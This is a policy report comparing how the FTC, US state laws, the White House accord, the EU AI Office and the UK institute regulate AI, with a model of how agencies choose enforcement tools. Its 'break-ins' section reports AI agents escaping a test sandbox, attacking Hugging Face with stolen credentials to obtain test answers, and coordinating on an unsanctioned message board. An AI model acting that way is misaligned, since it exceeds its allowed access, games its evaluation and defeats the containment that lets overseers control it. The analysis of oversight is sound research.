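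The FTC's "click to cancel" rule, issued in October 2024 despite many opponents, would have required about 106,000 businesses to make ending a subscription as easy as starting one. If a proposed rule would affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, the FTC must publish an early analysis of its costs and alternatives. The Commission estimated a smaller effect and skipped that analysis. The official presiding over its hearing then found that, even at the lowest professional rates, the cost would exceed $100 million unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of help. The Commission issued the rule anyway, with only a final analysis. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule because the FTC had skipped the early analysis. The ruling came days before companies had to comply with the main provisions.

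The FTC could have avoided the defeat by publishing the missing analysis and taking comments on it. The judges did not say that the agency lacked the power to write the rule, and *Loper Bright* played no real part. The CPSC lost its window-blind rule through a similar mistake, but in the FTC's case Congress had created the extra step that the agency missed.

In September 2025, eleven weeks after the ruling, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The agency had sued under a 2010 law on online subscriptions. The settlement included $1.5 billion for refunds, far more than the rule would have given Amazon's customers immediately. But it changed the cancellation process only at Amazon, not nearly everywhere as the rule would have.

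The same month, the FTC gave up defending its rule against noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival. A Texas judge had blocked the rule in August 2024, finding that the agency had no power to issue it. The FTC instead settled with a pet cremation company over the clauses in its contracts. Both the court and the new commissioners pushed the agency from a rule toward individual cases. The commissioners had opposed the rule from the start, so they might have abandoned it even if the judge had upheld it.

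### An AI order made and set aside

The FTC has done most of its work on AI through consent orders. These typically last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can face fines, so an order gives the agency power over that firm that it otherwise lacks. Some have been strict, such as the 2023 order in which the drugstore chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

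Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with many uses, including writing customer reviews. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that a user could enter a few words and receive a detailed review full of invented facts, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. The commissioners approved the case three to two. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, thought the agency was punishing a tool because somebody might misuse it.

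Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the Commission set aside the Rytr order, finding that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law.

The dissenters had a reasonable argument, because people can also use a text generator to draft honest reviews. But the order was easier to withdraw than a rule would have been. Under the *State Farm* ruling, an agency that withdraws a finished rule must give reasons that hold up in court. When an agency withdraws a consent order, the only company bound by it usually welcomes the change, and people misled by fake reviews have almost no way to sue. Any AI regulator that settles because few will oppose the settlement can therefore expect little opposition if it later cancels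 it.

### The AI bodies and their powers

The Supreme Court's rulings on deference, deadlines, juries and removal do not directly bind state regulators, and the most detailed AI safety laws in the United States are state laws. California passed the first, SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The federal government relies on a testing center, CAISI, and on companies' promises to the White House.

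| Body or law | Who enforces it | Power to write rules or stop a release | Penalties | Tool used first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal Trade Commission** | The commissioners, through settlements and lawsuits | Can write rules slowly; can stop a product only through an order or a court | None for most first offenses; over $50,000 for each breach of a rule or order | Consent orders |
| **California SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | State attorney general | Almost no rules; cannot stop a release | Up to $1 million a violation | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
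| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | The office can write rules; cannot stop a release | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Registration, safety frameworks and incident reports |
| **Illinois SB 315** (from January 2027) | State attorney general | Cannot stop a release | Civil penalties | Safety frameworks, with outside audits from 2028 |
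| **CAISI** | Nobody | Neither | None | Voluntary testing |
| **White House accord** | Nobody | Neither | None | Companies' own controls and auditors |

### What the states gave up

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to be able to shut a model down, and let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year, and Newsom signed it after it was weakened further.

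SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also earn over $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The state therefore enforces a standard that each company wrote for itself, and a company can lower its risk of violating that standard by promising less.

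The first public dispute under the law came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The disagreement was about what OpenAI had meant by its own wording, and regulators should expect such disputes when companies draft the standard. The group could not sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

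New York's legislature also first tried to control releases, passing a RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. In return, New York gained an office that can write rules, which California lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois added annual independent audits, the first such requirement in a state law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

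The governors of California and New York removed the strongest enforcement tool before any regulator could drift away from it. The New York office could still drift toward less contested tools if it never uses its power to write rules.

Even disclosure laws are open to challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects. Reports on whether a model can help build a weapon are more factual, so they should be easier to defend, but a developer could still make the same argument against SB 53.

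### Testing and promises

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before and after release. Like the rest of NIST, it cannot force a company to cooperate.

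Cooperation can still fix problems quickly. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. But if a company refuses to fix a flaw, CAISI can only publish its findings or stop cooperating, while NHTSA could begin a formal case.

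The White House accord has a similar weakness. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the four-point plan, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far the models act as their developers intend), prevent their models from hacking, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review the results.

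The accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed on some dates with the companies in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board committee review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

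The carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking at least included an agreed test, so outsiders could count how many cars passed. But under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standard. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own standard, but nobody has agreed on what would count as failing.

The accord could become more binding if someone enforced it as a public promise. The FTC has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deception, and it could treat a broken safety commitment the same way. But Duball noted that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC. Ferguson is now a vice chair of the task force, which makes a surprise enforcement case unlikely.

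### The break-ins

The pressure behind the accord came from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly with stolen credentials, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

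METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It judged that most were trying more to learn how OpenAI scored the test than to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The agents reached five customer datasets.

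California's new law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. SB 53 covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to bring out that behavior. Reports go to the governor's emergency office, and the public does not see them. Lawmakers had a disaster in mind, but the law's first serious test was a break-in that did modest damage and had alarming implications.

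Other companies had incidents like OpenAI's. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests. A containment rule would have suited the problem, since several firms had made the same kind of mistake, but nobody in the United States had the power to issue one quickly.

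### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general used the powers they already had. A coalition wrote to OpenAI demanding information and warning that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, four months after the break-in. Florida had already sued OpenAI over a different matter, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

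Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The first is roughly equivalent to the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive acts, and the second covers harm to a whole community. He argues that OpenAI falsely told the public that it tested models under strict control, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

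OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Those figures are the strongest argument for enforcement with subpoenas, since neither SB 53 nor the company's own reports had revealed the full number. OpenAI says it has isolated its tests better, tightened internet access and added monitoring. It also had a good reason to turn off the filters, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try.

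As in the *Wheels* case, arguing that the harm was foreseeable lets the government proceed without first writing a standard, here one for safe testing. But a judge or jury must then decide, after the event, how good the sandbox should have been.

The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it named. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size. Counting every person OpenAI misled could make the total very large. The court orders Bonta requested matter more, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, and a settlement could add an outside monitor, as Fiat Chrysler's did.

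Either outcome may be far off. California cities and counties sued paint makers in 2000 over lead paint in homes, also as a public nuisance, and did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. A judgment would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta would learn what the court expected but would have no duty to meet it unless the state sued them too.

### Federal attempts to override the states

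Technology companies and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill. In November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out.

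In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states and told the FTC to issue a policy statement on when federal law blocks state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a statute, a valid federal rule or a win in court to do that.

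Congress looks unlikely to pass an AI statute soon. By the end of September 2026 it was at an impasse, and Trump opposed federal AI legislation, according to Duball. Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. Many members would probably demand a federal safety standard in exchange for overriding state AI laws, so opposition to any such standard also helps keep those laws in force.

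A federal rule would have to go through the FTC's slow procedure and would face a lawsuit from the states. The policy statement avoids both because it is only guidance, which also means it cannot override anything. If the Justice Department relied on it in court, the judge could reject the FTC's reading of its own statute under *Loper Bright*.

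## European Union and United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026: the tools of AI oversight

The European Union (EU) has a binding safety law for the most capable AI models, while Congress has never passed such a law. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce it against the companies that develop those models. American judges and presidents have no formal say over the Commission, so if they are the main cause of drift, a European regulator should be more willing to use its strongest tools.

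### The powers over models

The Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models and have a policy on copyright. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. These models are the most advanced, trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). California's threshold is ten times higher.

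The European Commission's AI Office handles enforcement. It has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission's pages *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the text of the office's main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| **91** | Demand documents and information | A written request giving the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
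| **92** | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if needed | Too little information under Article 91, or a suspected systemic risk |
| **93** | Require a developer to obey the Act or reduce a risk | For a risk, an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| **93** | Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A judgment that this is necessary and appropriate |
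| **101** | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings and a chance for the developer to reply |

The Commission cannot take a model off the market itself. It tells the developer to do so and can fine a developer that refuses.

Before using any of the powers in Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers, in talks under Article 93, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. American consent orders work in much the same way.

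In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office called technical talks with companies "a first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It said it would use its formal powers where talks were not enough. European lawmakers wrote those talks into the Act, much as Congress told the CPSC to defer to voluntary standards, so relying on them is not drift. It would become drift if talks failed and the AI Office still left its other powers unused.

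### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves open how a company should assess and reduce systemic risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills much of that gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a risk framework and to assess each model throughout its life, including before release. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The risks it must consider include a model automating AI research. The company must also report to the AI Office on each model, including how it has used the model to develop or test others. Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which is also a weakness of California's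 SB 53. But the code at least gives them all the same list of risks and steps.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

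Signatories of the EU code of practice get what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "increased trust". Other companies must show compliance in another way, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. Article 101 supports that expectation because it requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

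The code also makes the Commission's decisions easier to defend. Suppose the Commission thinks a company tested a dangerous model in a badly isolated environment. If the company signed the code, the Commission can compare the company's testing with steps that the company and most of its rivals accepted, and a court would mostly have to decide what happened. If the company did not sign, the Commission has to work out what Article 55 requires of that company and defend its interpretation before judges who have never considered the question.

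This gives the Commission a reason to stay close to the code even where it thinks the code is too weak. But a company that breaks the code has not necessarily broken the law, and a signatory could still argue in court, as Meta did in public, that parts of the code go further than the Act.

### Standards that arrived late

For AI systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, lawmakers relied on harmonized standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover, though it may comply in other ways.

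The standards were not ready in time. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, opposed delaying the Act and said the standards had to be finished, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay that depended on when the standards were ready.

Lawmakers agreed to fixed dates instead. The duties for most high-risk systems, due in August 2026, will now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Forty large companies had signed a petition in 2025 to "stop the clock". Courts played no part in the delay, which happened because the binding duties depended on voluntary standards, so slow committees could hold up the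 law.

From December 2, 2026, the same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. As with the FTC's rule on impersonation, no industry had much interest in defending such systems. The amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Until August 2026 the AI Office could inspect a model only if the developer agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in May. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that around the same time Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came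 at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that after August the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed.

The Commission quickly used its new powers, sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by August 26 (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to the consultancy Nemko Digital, the Commission asked how the companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

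The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins their agents had committed during tests that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations in the EU.

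On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the possible timing as December, or January if they slip. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so it had used only the first of its powers in these cases. But it used that power when voluntary cooperation fell short, which is what the AI Office had said the Commission would do.

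### Does the Act cover testing?

The break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover them. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer sells it or puts it into service (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The lawmakers' explanatory note extends this exemption to testing of commercial products (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 2(6) separately exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research.

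In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption more narrowly. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for the developer's own use in the EU, so a company that uses a new system for its everyday work has arguably put it into service, even if no customer ever sees it. The exemption would then cover only what came before that use. This reading would help the Commission with models that companies keep for themselves, but not obviously with a model that escapes during a test. It also depends on use in the EU, and much of the work takes place in the United States.

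The Commission's better argument probably rests on Article 55. Pistillo notes that the Act and the code require developers of covered models to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. The Commission could argue that a company that sold a model in Europe should have assessed the danger of losing control of it during testing. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If any of the models were already on the European market during the tests, Article 2(8) would not protect those tests.

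The exemption is still broadly worded, and no court has interpreted it. The FDA lost its claim to regulate laboratory tests after it put that claim into a rule that laboratories could challenge. A formal decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would carry a similar risk for the Commission, because a loss could leave it without authority over testing until lawmakers changed the Act. Binding commitments would avoid a court ruling on the exemption.

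### The record under the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some idea of its habits. Since August 2023, the DSA has required very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, which is close to what Article 55 requires of AI developers. In a log updated on November 6, 2026, the Commission lists 76 information requests, 16 sets of formal proceedings, three decisions accepting commitments and three fines.

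The first figure overstates how often the Commission acted, because it counts a request once for each service that received it. Seventeen of the 76 entries come from one day in January 2024. Even so, requests were by far the Commission's most common tool. The table gives the time from the opening of proceedings to each commitment or fine.

| Company | Opened | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
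| TikTok, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Commitments, August 2024 | 3½ |
| AliExpress, some of the issues | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |
| TikTok, advertising | February 2024 | Commitments, December 2025 | 21½ |
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 23½ |
| AliExpress, remaining issues | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |

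Securing commitments took about 13 months on average, and imposing fines took almost twice as long. In the fastest case, the Commission threatened to suspend TikTok's rewards program. TikTok suspended it within two days and then promised not to bring it back.

On December 5, 2025, the Commission ended two other cases, against TikTok and X, which had both failed to give the public a proper record of the advertisements they carried. The Commission accepted TikTok's offer to fix its record. X did not settle, and the Commission fined it over its advertising record and two other failings. These outcomes suggest that the Commission punishes companies that will not settle, which gives others a good reason to do so.

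The AliExpress case matters most for AI because the Commission fined the company for failing to assess and reduce risks properly (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission imposed its largest DSA fine without a detailed technical standard for what counts as a good risk assessment. It apparently reduced the fine because the law was new, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal, and if the Commission loses in court, it could become more cautious.

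The Commission has moved more slowly against the largest American companies. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and was still issuing preliminary findings 31 months later, when it objected to scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The log lists 13 information requests for Google's services and no formal proceedings. Two of the three fines went to shopping platforms with Chinese owners. The sale of illegal goods may be easier to prove than harm from a social network, so this pattern is weak evidence that the Commission avoids American targets.

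The Commission opened its first proceedings under the DSA about four months after the duties began. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026, it will have taken about as long under the AI Act. If the case then takes as long as the three DSA cases did, a fine would come between July 2028 and April 2029, when the models involved will probably be obsolete.

The DSA gives the Commission a second way to act on AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok, X's AI tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. In August it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must now assess the risks the service creates for its European users. The maximum DSA fine is 6 percent of turnover, twice the limit for model developers under the AI Act. But the DSA covers services that people use, so it probably would not apply to a laboratory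 test.

### The United Kingdom: testing without powers

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when leading developers agreed at a summit to let governments test their models before release. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work to crime and national security. The institute cannot require a company to share a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Like CAISI in the United States, it has access to unreleased models because companies choose to share them.

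In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025 the British institute had examined more than 30 models and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried to break. It had therefore been studying unreleased models for well over a year before the Commission could demand access to any model. The institute can embarrass a company by publishing what it finds, but a company that dislikes the results could withhold its next model.

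The Labour government promised in July 2024 to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed a bill to create an AI authority, but bills from individual members seldom become law without the government's support. The institute's reliance on voluntary testing is not drift, because Parliament has never given it a stronger tool.

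### American pressures in Europe

The European Commission avoids several obstacles that American agencies face. The Act itself sets out the duties of model developers, so the Commission can enforce them without first writing a rule. Companies can seldom challenge an EU law itself, because the treaties require them to show that it concerns them individually. The Commission can also impose a fine without a jury, though the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or raise it. No single politician can dismiss the Commission's leaders at will or withdraw the Act, but Parliament and the member governments are willing to postpone parts of it together, as they did with the rules for high-risk systems.

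Judges can still review every decision the Commission makes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A company that has offered commitments has little reason to ask for review, so settlements are as attractive in Brussels as in Washington.

Political pressure also remains, some of it from the United States. The Trump administration criticized the code when it appeared. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. The AI Office has little protection from such disputes because it is part of the same Commission that negotiates trade with Washington.

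Like the American agencies, the AI Office depends on companies for evidence. Under Article 92, it can test models itself or hire independent experts, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate the most capable models.

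## Which tools an AI regulator is likely to favour

The history of older agencies can help predict what AI regulators will do only if AI regulators face similar pressures. A simple model of how an agency picks a tool makes it easier to see which pressures mattered most and how they might change for AI.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose an agency values a tool as follows:

Value = B(1 − c·l) − K − c·D

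B is the safety benefit if the tool takes effect, c is the chance that someone challenges it in court, and l is the chance that the agency then loses. K is the cost of preparing the tool, and D is the cost of defending it. A loss in court wipes out the whole benefit, so the expected benefit is B(1 − c·l). The numbers below are illustrative, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Suppose an ambitious rule has a benefit of 100, the probability that firms sue is 0.9 (c = 0.9), and the agency loses 60 percent of its cases, as NHTSA did up to 1978. The chance of losing the benefit is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, so the expected benefit is 46. Subtracting 20 for preparation and 18 for the expected cost of defense leaves a net benefit of 8. A recall has a benefit of only 30, but firms seldom fight it, so its expected net benefit is 23.4.

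| Tool | B | c | l | K | D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious rule, agency usually loses | 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Recall | 30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 23.4 |
| Ambitious rule, agency usually wins | 100 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Ambitious rule, lawsuits rare | 100 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 78.4 |
| Rule that copies industry practice | 45 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15 | 20 | 27.1 |

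If the agency expects to lose only 20 percent of its cases, which is close to NHTSA's record since 1978, the ambitious rule is worth 44, well above the recall. The chance of a lawsuit matters even more. Coglianese put the chance that a car safety rule ends in a court decision at about 2 percent. At that rate the rule is worth 78.4, even if the agency loses most of its cases. Fear of judges alone therefore cannot explain why an agency would turn to recalls. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a lawsuit would have to exceed 71 percent for the recall to be worth more than the rule.

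The 2 percent figure mostly reflects minor amendments, so an ambitious rule is much more likely than that to end up in court. Court challenges could therefore explain why NHTSA stopped writing its most demanding rules, but not why it wrote fewer rules of every kind.

A staff shortage could have the same effect without any lawsuits. If K measures staff time, the 20 units that one rule takes would be enough for four recalls, worth 93.6 together. That is more than the rule is worth even when lawsuits are rare. An agency that loses staff would therefore move toward recalls, as long as it could find enough dangerous products. Staff cuts may explain part of the CPSC's record.

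Political cost needs its own term, P, which the agency pays whether or not anyone sues:

Value = B(1 − c·l) − K − c·D − P

P is the political damage an agency suffers through angry drivers, hostile hearings, smaller budgets and lost powers. NHTSA suffered such damage over the seat-belt interlock. If lawsuits are rare, P would have to be 55 higher for the rule than for the recall before the agency preferred the recall. If a lawsuit is likely but the agency usually wins, a gap of 21 is enough.

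A new administration can also drop an unfinished rule, which wastes the agency's preparation. Suppose the chance of this is one in two. If lawsuits are rare, the rule is still worth 29.2, more than the recall. If a lawsuit is likely but the agency usually wins, the rule is worth only 12. Either risk alone leaves the rule worth more than the recall, but together they make it worth less. This may be why attempts to find one cause of drift keep running into exceptions.

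The agency can avoid much of the risk by asking for less. A rule that requires what most firms already do has a smaller benefit, but few firms will fight it, and it ranks slightly above the recall in the table. NHTSA wrote mostly this kind of rule after 2002.

### What legal scholars add

Magill's account of how agencies choose between rules, individual cases and guidance fits this model. Judges make agencies give reasons for almost every other choice, but not for this one. Magill considered several justifications for this exception and found none convincing. She thinks judges influence the choice indirectly, which in the model means mostly by changing l and D. In *Chrysler*, judges made it riskier for the agency to set demanding car standards, and in *Wheels* they made it safer for the agency to order recalls. The first few judgments about AI could similarly affect regulators' choice of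 tools for years.

White House review makes it politically harder to issue rules but not to decide formal cases. According to Stack's *Agency Statutory Interpretation and Policymaking Form* (2009), officials deciding a formal case may not discuss it privately with the White House. A federal court applied that ban to the president in 1993, after environmental groups alleged that his staff had lobbied members of a committee deciding whether to grant an exception to the Endangered Species Act. But Stack also notes that the number of cases agencies bring depends partly on who is president, so cases face political pressure too.

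*Strategic Instruments* (Tiller and Spiller, 1999) presents a more elaborate model, in which judges also have limited time. An agency that faced no court review would pick the tool that takes it the least work. If a court can reverse it, the agency may choose a tool that takes more work because that tool also makes review more work for the court. For example, it might bring many separate cases instead of writing one rule, so that judges who dislike the policy have to overturn it repeatedly. An AI regulator might do this, but the older agencies seldom needed to, because recalls and settlements already took less work than rules. The model also leaves out Congress and the president, and both mattered a great deal at NHTSA and the CPSC.

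Besides rules and cases, *Game Theory and the Structure of Administrative Law* (Givati, 2014) covers advance rulings, in which a firm asks the agency about a plan before acting on it, and licensing, in which the firm must have approval first. The EU AI Office's early talks with developers work a little like advance rulings. Licensing shifts the burden of delay to the firm, which is much of the reason that the FDA's drug approvals lasted.

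Some agencies keep doing what they have always done. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, makes policy almost entirely by deciding cases, according to Open Casebook. An AI regulator's early habits could also last. *Process choice*, a review of a book on regulation by lawsuit, found that researchers had done surprisingly little work on why regulators choose one procedure over another, so forecasts of their choices should be modest.

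### How AI differs from older products

NHTSA can show a defect by counting failures of a part. An AI model has no comparable part, and some failures are normal, such as skilled testers getting around safeguards. A developer accused over such a failure could answer, as General Motors did about its X-cars, that rival products were no better. A regulator that orders a fix because a model performs badly would therefore run a high risk of losing in court, whereas it could prove a missed deadline much more easily.

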